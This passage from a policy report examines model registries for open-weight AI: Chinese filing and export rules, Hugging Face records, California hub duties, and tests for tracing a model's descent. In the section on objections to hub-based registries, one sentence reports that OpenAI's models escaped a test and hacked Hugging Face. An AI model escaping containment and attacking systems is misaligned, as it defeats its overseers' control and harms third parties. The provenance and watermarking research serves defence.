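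It is not entirely clear whether someone who publishes weights counts as a "technical supporter". Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, confirm that technical supporters of deep synthesis services must make an algorithm filing if those services can influence public opinion. An official could argue that a company whose weights run inside a hundred public chatbots supports all of them. In Baidu's case, however, the supporter sold products to business clients. Someone who posts weights for anonymous downloaders has no such relationship and may never learn who deploys them.

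The CAC's notices for July to October 2026 include ten generative AI services that run on the phone itself, so a service can need a filing even when the model runs on the user's own device. Unlike a set of files on a hub, these services are finished products with an identifiable company behind them.

The question matters less for the best-known models because their developers also run public chatbots in China and have to file those. Jernite and colleagues list DeepSeek among the filed services. But the filing describes the hosted product, and some of that product's safeguards, such as a list of blocked keywords, are not included in the weights. The weights do include whatever the developer trained into the model. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have some political discipline built into the weights at release. People who download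 a filed model therefore get only some of the safeguards that officials tested.

### What a company files when it deploys someone else's open model

The duty to file falls mainly on whoever offers the model to the public. A Shanghai bank that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers for its analysts doesn't have to file, because it offers nothing to the public. If the bank launches a customer app that calls DeepSeek's own filed service, it needs only the local registration.

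The rules are less clear for companies that host a model themselves and offer it to the public. The CAC reserves local registration for applications that directly call a filed model's capabilities through an interface "or by other means". A company that serves an unaltered copy of a filed model from its own machines could argue that it qualifies under "other means". The argument is weaker if the company has fine-tuned the model, because officials tested a different version, and a careful company would prepare for a full filing. Hosting providers would also need a full filing if officials regard their paid interfaces as public-facing. Bit Wise's sources say the CAC interprets that term broadly and sometimes includes products meant only for businesses.

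If nobody has filed an American open-weight model in China, a start-up that builds a public chatbot on it cannot call a filed version. The start-up would have to make the full filing itself and document the sources and legality of training data it has never seen. Makers of derivatives would face a similar difficulty under the American registry design. Intentionally or not, the Chinese rule therefore favours open models that Chinese developers have already filed.

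The filing system does not cover people who never offer a service. On this reading, someone in Chengdu who uploads a version of Kimi K3 with its refusals removed has no duty to file with the CAC, though they may be breaking other Chinese laws.

### Ideas for tiers, and talks with developers

In 2026 Chinese scholars proposed rules for open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a roundtable that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology should go through a filing. Under Chen's proposal, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle keep core technology that bears on national security unpublished, or share it only within a strictly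 controlled circle. Chen presents filing as part of a new system for open-source technology, which is consistent with the reading that uploads need no filing today.

Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a negative list that would bar developers from publishing weights that would help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or help an attacker find vulnerabilities. Her test depends on what the model can do, while Chen's depends on how strategically important the technology is. Both are academic proposals, as is the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence. Zhou Hui, who also supports tiers, led the group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that drafted the law as a suggestion to legislators, without a commission from any state body.

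The government's deliberations are known only through the press. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had led meetings about curbing foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies present. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), which summarises the same report, the talks covered open and closed models, and officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence. Any limits might apply only to future models, and the government might not adopt them.

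Open releases continued during those talks. Webster infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because the government could have stopped them by legal or other means. He thinks they see clear benefits in open release, such as goodwill abroad, business for Chinese cloud companies and pressure on American rivals' prices. Chinese models also trail American ones by several months, so Beijing can expect new dangers to appear in the United States first and still have time to block a release at home. A more practical reason, a senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang, is that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale.

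This reasoning depends on Chinese open models lagging behind. If they caught up, officials would lose their early warning. Webster says officials might change their minds after a cyber catastrophe traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen. Even then, he argues, they might require safeguards in training before they banned publication.

### The export registration of October 2026

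On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reprints the announcement. The revised list was a draft, open for comment until 15 November, but the announcement also introduced the first binding measure, a registration duty that took effect at once and lasts until the revised list comes into force. Companies must register on the Commerce Ministry's website before exporting a technology on the draft list. The duty also covers exports that have begun but are not complete.

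Under the announcement, a company must register if it transfers ownership of technology abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. An open licence permits use by anyone, including people abroad, and the first registrations suggest that the ministry counts open release as export. About a week later, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). Cailianshe's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some models it had recently released and some it was about to release.

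This makes the Chinese measure the closest rule in force to a compulsory advance notice of a weight release. But the form is poorly suited to that purpose. It has fields for the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal, while someone releasing free weights has no particular recipient or destination and charges nothing. The listed fields do not include safety tests.

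According to Stan, the post by Yuyuan Tantian lists three thresholds for large models: training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capabilities among the top ten in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the second, but technology that is already public, including K3, is exempt. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro after the duty took effect, so that release would probably have required registration.

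When the new list takes effect, licensing will replace registration, but the requirement will be mild for open releases. According to the Commerce Ministry's explanation, reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), open-sourcing an AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, so a company could in most cases export as soon as it had filed. The controls would cover installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad, though a company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. They would not cover access through a paid interface, an app or a website. The list would ban the export of some technology outright, including AI-driven tools that generate and mutate malicious code and, according to the Yuyuan Tantian post, large models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data".

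The draft is therefore gentler on open weights than Chen's scheme, which would have required a security assessment for frontier releases. Oddly, a company may need an ordinary licence to give a restricted model to one foreign buyer, but gets an automatic licence to release the same model to the whole world. The ministry presents this as support for open-source cooperation. If its main concern were who ends up with the technology, it would make public release harder to license than a transfer to one buyer.

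As with the CAC's filings, it is unclear whether registration is a form of monitoring or of permission. In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said registration was meant to help it learn about demand for exports, improve management and guard against risk, which sounds like monitoring. The announcement sets no waiting period and gives no grounds for refusal. Yet the state-linked account wrote of companies obtaining rights, as if they had received permission. The ministry could also stop granting licences automatically without creating a new procedure.

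Some in the industry welcomed the procedure. A start-up founder told Cailianshe that smaller companies previously had to judge for themselves what was allowed and held back from foreign business to be safe.

### China's duties beside the American proposals

For its filing, the CAC examines a chatbot's answers to the Chinese public, whereas the American model registry is designed to record how a developer built and tested a model. The table compares these two with the Chinese export registration and the company register in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

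| | CAC generative AI filing | Chinese export registration | American model registry (McKernon and colleagues) | FRONTIER Act company register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force until the new export list takes effect | Proposal | Bill |
| What a company files | Each public service | Each export of a listed technology | Each model family, with updates | The company itself |
| Trigger | Power to influence public opinion | Presence on the draft list | Size, compute, data or dangerous capabilities | Compute, revenue and spending |
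| When | Before launch, in practice | Before export | Before public access | Before developing or deploying a frontier model, then yearly |
| Main contents | Self-assessment, data sources, keyword list, test questions | Parties, destination, technology, use, value | Size, compute, data, security, test results | Names, addresses, owners, contacts |
| What the public sees | A short entry and a filing number | Nothing routinely | Whether a model is registered | The register |
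| Can the authority block a release? | Yes, by withholding acceptance | No stated power; licences to follow | Cannot refuse, but can suspend | Cannot refuse a complete statement; separate emergency orders |
| Does uploading weights trigger it? | Probably not | Apparently yes, for listed technology | Yes, above the threshold | No |
| Altered versions | A new public service may need its own filing | Only if the altered technology is listed | Short update, or a full filing after large changes | Not recorded |

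## Model hubs as informal registries

The filing rules in force or under debate seldom cover people who alter a published model and upload the result. The model hub Hugging Face does cover them, because it creates a page for every uploaded model, whatever its size. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million of these models, far more than the number of services in China's filing records. No law obliged Hugging Face to build this collection. Releasers fill in a page because they want people to find their models, and they decide most of what it contains.

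### What Hugging Face records

Hugging Face generates part of each record automatically. Every model has an identifier made up of the account's name and the model's, such as moonshotai/Kimi-K3. It also has a creation date, although models created before 2 March 2022 all show that date because the hub didn't record creation dates until then. The hub stores files with Git, a system for tracking changes, so visitors can see which account changed which file and when. Each large file has a hash, a short code computed from its contents, which changes if even one number in the weights is altered. The hub also counts downloads and "likes".

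The uploader supplies the rest: the model card and labels for the licence, task, languages, training data sets and related papers. Someone who uploads a derivative can name the base model and state how they altered it, for example by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model, or quantising it (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

Researchers can draw family trees from these declared links. In the tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, Laufer and colleagues found 146 derivatives over several generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantisation. Only two of those eighteen had derivatives of their own.

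### Two hub pages beside a registry entry

The table compares the fields in the American registry design with two Hugging Face pages. The page for Kimi K3 comes from a large company with good reason to describe its product. At the other extreme, JVGA's page for *Removed-Models-Reupload* has a one-sentence description: "Reupload of a few removed models." That page carried a warning about missing labels, but the hub still published it.

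| Registry field | Kimi K3's page | JVGA's page |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Account name; no legal form, registration number or emergency contact required | Account name |
| Model and status | Name and creation date; no field for the launch of Moonshot's paid service | A title that identifies none of the models |
| Openness | Kimi K3 License; files open to download | No licence shown |
| Size | 2.8 trillion parameters, which anyone can count from the files | Nothing on the front page |
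| Training compute | Optional text in the card | Nothing |
| Training data | Optional label and text; Moonshot has not disclosed the number of tokens | Nothing |
| Architecture | Readable from the files | The hub could not even determine which software library the model needs |
| Hardware and security | Optional text in the card | Nothing |
| Evaluations | Whatever results Moonshot chooses to publish | Nothing |
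| Purpose | Task label and free text | Nothing |
| Base model, for a derivative | Optional label | Nothing |
| Use after release | Downloads and likes | No likes and no download count |

K3's page is a good substitute for a registry entry for facts that are visible in the files, but a poor one for compute, data, security and risk tests. A developer that lies in a model card may also risk only losing the page.

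The hub page lets an official download the model and test it the same day, and it shows roughly how popular the model is. The registry design records neither the weights nor the number of users.

### ModelScope

Alibaba's ModelScope has similar pages with files, cards, licences and download counts. It is particularly important inside China, where the authorities had already banned Hugging Face when 404 Media published *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. China's Cybersecurity Law requires online platforms to verify the identity of users who post content, so a Chinese official can trace a ModelScope uploader more easily than an American official can trace a Hugging Face account opened with an email address.

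Many Chinese developers upload to both Hugging Face and ModelScope. Each site keeps its own accounts and download counts, so an official would have to compare the pages to learn that two entries describe the same model. The large studies of hub records covered Hugging Face, and the error rates they found may not hold for ModelScope.

### How often the records are incomplete

On 1 October 2022 Hugging Face held 74,970 models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found model cards for 32,111 of them, about 43%. The models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers then used a keyword search to see which standard sections uploaders had filled in.

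| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Uploaders explained how they trained a model far more often than how well it worked or where it failed. A keyword search can find a section on limitations but can't show whether it is accurate or useful, so these figures overstate how well models are documented.

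Lack of time is a weak excuse for missing documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had almost no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. But the employee could presumably only collect facts that were already available, and no outsider can write the sections on undisclosed data or private safety tests.

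By 2025 the share of models with a card had risen to 67%, according to Laufer and colleagues, but the median card was only 238 words long. When a model was derived from another, its card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", because some fine-tuning software writes a basic card for its user.

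Automation can help with record-keeping. In the 2022 data, two training tools had generated about 85% of the environmental impact sections. Similar tools could record the base model and the compute used for fine-tuning, which would save small developers most of the work of filling in a short registry form.

#### Licences, data and size

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) measured records by how much people use the models. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team had access to its internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They also took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, and paid trained annotators to research details that the hub's labels often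 lacked.

Among these popular models, those without a documented licence accounted for 31% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% in the years to 2022. Over the same period, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% to about 40%. A registry would need to know a model's size to apply its threshold, but the hub's own field gave a parameter count for only 23.6% of models. Estimating the missing counts from file sizes raised coverage to 98%.

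A licence label can be misleading. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 declared links and found that they differed in about 48,000 (15%). Most changes removed restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Developers who changed the licence on a Gemma derivative most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms. Some licences let a modifier choose new terms, so not every change is a breach, but a company that relies on the label could unknowingly break the original developer's conditions.

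None of these studies measured how often uploaders declare the wrong base model. The family trees contain only the links that uploaders reported, so a model whose uploader hides its origin appears to start a new family. An official can check a declaration by testing the weights, but not from the hub page alone.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% of a sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. The figure for evaluation is much higher than Liang's 15.4%, probably because the two teams chose different cards and counted differently. Over 80% of the cards in the 2025 sample had nothing on interpretability, meaning how a user might understand why the model gives a particular answer.

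#### What download counts measure

Download counts are the hub's most distinctive record, but they measure use only roughly. When developers of one popular program for running models test their code, the program automatically downloads OPT-125M, a small, old model, which inflates its count. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation for many of their comparisons. Counts can also understate use, because a hosting provider may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

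In the logs, groups that repackage models, mainly by compressing them or converting them to other formats, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A registry that listed only the original developers would miss the accounts from which many people get their models.

### What a hub can enforce

A releaser can gate a model, requiring people to accept conditions or share information about themselves before downloading it. Gated models accounted for 3.6% of downloads in 2025. A gate that collects contact details gives the releaser a list of the people who download the weights from the model's page, which no registry proposal would provide. The list doesn't include anyone who gets a copy from them.

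The hub can delete a model or suspend the account behind it. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must first take steps to reduce the risk that others will misuse their material, and can complain by email about decisions they disagree with. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model that its maker had trained on posts from a forum known for abuse. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) discusses this case and explains that such decisions are hard because a model can both contain objectionable content and serve as an open-ended tool. Moderators can recognise a forbidden photograph by looking at it, but they usually have to run a model to learn what it can produce. One person may also use an image model for abuse while another uses the same model for film design.

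Hugging Face has often enforced its policies after complaints. In July 2025, journalists working on Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* sent the company links to models made for producing sexual images of celebrities without their consent, and it removed only some of them. A later Transformer investigation, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found many similar tools still on the site, although Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content created without consent. The company had a record of these models and could delete them, but it apparently lacked a reliable way to find them or did not assign enough staff to the task.

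Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Users had begun organising on the chat service Discord before the announcement, 404 Media reported, and they moved thousands of the models to Hugging Face.

The move harmed record-keeping almost as much as the survival of the copies did. A re-upload has a new page, a new date and often a new account. Unless the uploader copies the old details, visitors can't see who made the model, how many people had already downloaded it or why the first hub banned it. An official registry could keep an entry after a removal and link later copies to it.

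### For and against a private registry

Using Hugging Face's records would save a government years of work. The site already covers foreign releasers and hobbyists, and it creates an entry when a model is published. Its staff can also act faster than a regulator, since they can disable a page without holding a hearing. The records are easy to copy. The labels of all 1.86 million models took up about 500 megabytes, or 10 gigabytes with the model cards, and Laufer and colleagues have published the whole collection. A small public office could copy the records regularly and add its own notes.

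The first objection to relying on model hubs as registries is inconsistent enforcement. In 2023 Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, and one of its co-founders cited the ban on political use in the terms of an underlying piece of software. 404 Media found that the site still hosted models that did the same with Joe Biden's voice. A private company may apply its rules unevenly, and an uploader has less recourse against it than against a public authority bound by administrative law. Outsiders can examine Hugging Face's published log of takedown requests, but they can't learn from it why the company chose to leave other models up.

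A hub's owner may also compete with the developers who use it. Nvidia, which agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, sells the processors that most developers use and publishes its own open-weight models. As owner, it would control its competitors' pages and hold detailed logs of their popularity. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to abuse this position, but a government that relied on the hub for official records would need rules on equal treatment and access to data.

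Hugging Face is also an American company. If the US government sanctioned Chinese laboratories, Hugging Face might have to remove the pages of many of its most popular models. Existing copies would stay in use, but the central public record of them would be lost. Other governments have little reason to make the contents of their registers depend on American foreign policy.

Finally, relying on one hub gives attackers a single target. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An intruder with enough access to a hub could replace both a model's files and the hashes shown with them. Users would notice only if somebody had stored the original hashes elsewhere.

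These objections are reasons not to make the hub's page the official record, but a registry could still use it as a source. The registry could store each large model's hub address and file hashes in its own database and ask the releaser only for what the page lacks. This would still miss releasers who avoid hubs altogether. Models can be released by other means, as when the French company Mistral first released its Mixtral model through a file-sharing link in December 2023.

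### How California makes hubs responsible

Under California's AB 853, model hubs "shall not knowingly make available" a generative AI system that fails to place the disclosures the state requires. The act dates from October 2025, and this duty takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any website or app from which Californians can download a system's weights or source code, with no exemption for small sites or free downloads. The text appears in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).

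These disclosures are hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio. Each mark records the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The requirement doesn't cover text, so a hub could offer Kimi K3, which accepts images but produces only text, without checking for marks. Neither the releaser nor the hub has to register anything.

A hub that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. The act counts each day as a separate violation for AI providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, but that clause leaves out hosting platforms. The act also doesn't define what counts as one violation for a hub. Knowingly hosting 100 non-compliant models would cost $500,000 if each model counts once, and could cost far more if each download counts.

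#### The change of September 2026

The original act required marks only from providers whose systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000, which California enacted on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect, removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The legislature knew the change was this broad, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, describes an expansion to all generative AI systems.

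The change probably widens the hubs' duty as well. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary written in August while the bill was pending, explains that the ban on hosting would cover an image model by a hobbyist anywhere in the world if the model lacks the marks and the hub knows it. Before the change, a hub had to worry only about weights from perhaps a dozen large companies.

A hub's liability therefore depends largely on the word "knowingly". A hub that receives a detailed complaint about a model would struggle to claim it didn't know, but the act doesn't require hubs to inspect every upload. This spares small sites an impossible task, but it also gives hubs some reason not to check. According to the commentary, a cautious platform would use an automatic filter, block Californian users, or accept weights only from uploaders who attest that they comply. An attestation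 would in effect add a compulsory field to the hub's record, though no registration law requires one.

The marking rule is hard to apply to open-weight models. The mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but anyone who has the weights can delete the marking step from the software or retrain the model not to add the mark. SB 1000 requires marks only "to the extent technically feasible". A court might read this as excusing open-weight image models from much of the duty, or it might decide that their releasers cannot lawfully offer them in California. Hubs will have to guess which reading applies until a court or the legislature settles the point.

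#### A small duty to notify

SB 1000 also contains a narrow duty to report altered models to an authority. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the licensed system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee who receives a notice then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and offering it, and must report back. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports having done neither, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General.

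The choice between ending permission and sending a notice matters for open models because releasers often grant permission they can't withdraw. The August commentary had criticised a draft that required termination. Under the final law, providers need not monitor or investigate licensees, so a releaser has no duty to search a hub for altered copies. But a derivative's page may name both the base model and the derivative's maker. Once the releaser has seen such a page and knows that the marks are gone, it could have difficulty arguing that it can't identify the licensee.

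#### The same method for registration

A legislature could use California's method to enforce a model registry by forbidding hubs from knowingly offering a large model unless its page shows a valid registration number. Moonshot AI would then need a number to reach users through Hugging Face, even if American officials could never collect a fine in Beijing. The customer duty proposed by McKernon and colleagues would apply the same kind of pressure, but it would require thousands of businesses to act rather than a few hubs.

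Deciding which uploads need a registration number would be the difficult part. Hugging Face doesn't require uploaders to state training compute, and its size field is usually empty. It could instead ask for a number only when an upload contains very large files, which would leave ordinary hobbyists unaffected. However, a quantised copy of a registered model might be small enough to escape the check, and an uploader could enter another model's number.

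## How a registry could recognise copies and altered versions

Someone uploading a model to a hub can enter a false registration number, so an official has to check the number by comparing the uploaded model with the registered one. The easiest comparison takes minutes but recognises only exact copies. Methods that recognise altered versions take more work and sometimes give the wrong answer.

### Hashes and signatures

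Hubs already compute a hash for each large file, and a registry could store these hashes. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, 1.234, and its file contains only the digits 1234. The table shows what SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces for this file and two slightly altered versions.

| Weight | File contents | First eight characters of the hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1.234, as released | 1234 | 03ac6742 |
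| 1.2345, after a little more training | 12345 | 5994471a |
| 1.23, after rounding | 123 | a665a459 |

A slightly altered copy of a model has almost the same weights as the original but a completely different hash, so comparing hashes can't show that one came from the other. A matching hash is practically conclusive evidence that two files are identical, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

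A stored hash of Kimi K3 would identify a plain re-upload, like those that followed Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM 2. It would not identify a quantised copy, or even a copy that someone had only converted to another file format. Many people download such versions, so a registry that held only the original hashes would miss a lot of ordinary use.

A hash also doesn't show who published a file, but a developer can show this by signing the model. Software hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key that only the developer controls. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that does this for models of any format and size. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a version in which the user enters the identity they expect and the software checks the files against it. HiddenLayer, a security company that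 helped write the specification, names NVIDIA's model catalogue as an early adopter.

Signatures would help if an intruder replaced both a model's files and its hashes on a hub, because the intruder could not sign the new hashes as Moonshot. They do little against someone who wants to hide a model's origin, who can leave the signature out. Sharif, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds that signing covers stored files but not a hosted model's answers. A hosting provider's customer never sees the files, so has no signature to check.

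### Bills of materials

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines a software bill of materials as a nested inventory of the components in a program. The current general standard is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners issued in July 2026 to replace a US list from 2021.

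In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large democracies, published a supplement on AI systems, with its first minimum elements for their software bills of materials (SBOMs). These include a system's models, data sets, software, providers and licences, according to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI expects the guidance to change as the technology does.

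Like the base-model labels on hubs, a bill of materials is self-declared. It saves an official a great deal of work when the company is honest and careful. But Sharif notes that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. Cursor could have left Kimi K2.5 out of a bill of materials for Composer 2, and an official could not have detected the omission from the document alone.

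### Testing the weights for descent

If a developer declares no origin for a model, or a false one, an official can look for evidence of its origin in the weights. Training from scratch starts from random numbers, while fine-tuning usually changes the parent model's weights only slightly, so closely matching weights suggest a shared origin.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether one model descends from another. It starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that developers trained the two models independently, from separate random starting weights, and looks for evidence against it. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small processing units. For each unit in one model, the test finds the most similar unit in the other. If the models are independent, unit 1 is no more likely to match unit 1 than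 unit 734, but if one descends from the other, units tend to match those with the same number.

The test then converts this agreement into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. In a simpler version of the test, the tester shuffles the first model's units 99 times, in ways that don't change its behaviour, and compares the original and each shuffled copy with the second model. If the original is closer to the second model than all 99 copies are, the p-value is 1/(99 + 1), or 0.01, because if the two models were independent, the original would be closest by chance once in 100 tries on average.

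The main test's p-values for related models were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. This held even for Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers extended Llama 2's training by 37.5%. The researchers also trained two models with the same data and design but different random starts, and the test correctly treated them as independent. Composer 2 would be a harder case than Llemma, because Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as the base model's.

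The exact p-values hold only if the models share an architecture and nobody has rearranged the weights to disguise them. Zhu and colleagues offer a more robust test for other cases. Its results behaved like p-values across 141 pairs of independent models, but this is not mathematically guaranteed. Neither test can tell whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third. A registry could help, because a dated entry with file hashes is good evidence of which model existed first.

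Distillation is a bigger gap. A student model starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher. Their method therefore cannot reveal an undeclared teacher, which matters if EU officials count the teacher's compute towards the student's total.

The computing required is a smaller obstacle. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of all 15 gigabytes, and compares this sample with 37 base models in about two minutes. The paper puts the number of repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million. At two minutes per repository, 100 ordinary computers could scan them all in about 40 days.

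The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model if the user supplies the candidate parents. The maker of Monarch-7B published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and the tool estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29. Small contributions are easier to miss. *SELF* (2025), which compares three weight-based tests, reports that all three failed to detect a merged model containing very little of its parent, TinyLlama.

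### Testing the answers alone

Outsiders can't download Composer 2, so without Cursor's cooperation they could test it only by sending it prompts and reading its output. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model and its possible parent up to several thousand short random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. Because unrelated models often match too, the researchers also measure how often the suspect model matches each of a set of control models. They report descent only if it matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches every control.

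The accuracy of reported matches depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than one in ten reported matches was correct on the more varied of two benchmarks. False matches can occur when, for instance, two medical models resemble each other only because they learned from similar texts.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests for descent using multiple-choice questions that the parent model gets wrong in a way unrelated models rarely do, because a shared mistake is better evidence of descent than a shared correct answer. In one example, a descendant of Qwen-2.5-7B repeated 39 of its parent's 40 choices, while an unrelated Qwen model repeated 10.

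The table sets out the main results for tests of both kinds.

| Test | What it needs | Tested on | Related models found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 210 pairs from 21 models | All 69 related pairs | Set by the p-value threshold, if the assumptions hold |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | 13 derivatives | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 comparisons |
| *SELF* (2025) | Weights | 65 models | 97.9% | 1% of unrelated comparisons |
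| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | Over 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 770 pairs from 56 models | 87.8% | 1% of unrelated pairs |

Some of these results are less certain than they look because the benchmarks were small. Zero errors in 107 comparisons is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%. The models were also much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Zhu and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion.

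Tests that rely on a model's answers are also sensitive to how a company has set up its service. Zhang and colleagues reran the method of Nikolić and colleagues on their own models, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method scored 0.988 when every model received plain prompts, but 0.556 when each received prompts in its recommended format.

*CertClaim* (2026) reports on methods for checking whether a coding service runs the model it advertises, in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Five existing methods wrongly flagged between 0% and 67% of honest services. An official who relied on the worst method would accuse most honest providers of swapping the model.

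### Marks placed in the weights before release

A developer can make a model easier to recognise by marking it before publication. One method is to plant a fingerprint, a secret question to which the model gives an unusual answer. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) cites an example from earlier work in which the marked model replies "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany. An inspector who knows enough of these questions can recognise the model through a hosting provider's ordinary interface.

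A text watermark makes a model slightly more likely to use certain words, so that a detector can recognise the model's text. Developers of closed models can add this bias as the model generates text, but users of open weights control that step and can switch it off. The bias therefore has to be in the weights. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) does this by changing a model's final layer. Its detector recognised at least 99% of marked texts in most tests, with false alarms on 1% of unmarked ones.

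People often alter models in ways that weaken or remove these watermarks, without meaning to hide anything. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested text watermarks against four such changes in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*: quantisation, merging, fine-tuning and pruning, which removes some of the weights. No watermark survived all four. Newer designs are more durable. The watermark of Bakshi and colleagues is harder to erase by fine-tuning than earlier ones, though training a model to follow instructions still weakens it, and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) addresses merging.

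Marks also come too late for models that are already public, as *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out. Moonshot could mark a future model but not the copies of K3 on other people's disks. Detecting Bakshi and colleagues' mark also requires the original, unmarked final layer, which the developer has to keep secret. An authority would have to rely on Moonshot to run the detector or require Moonshot to file the layer, and storing the layer there would give thieves another reason to attack the registry.

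### What a match can prove

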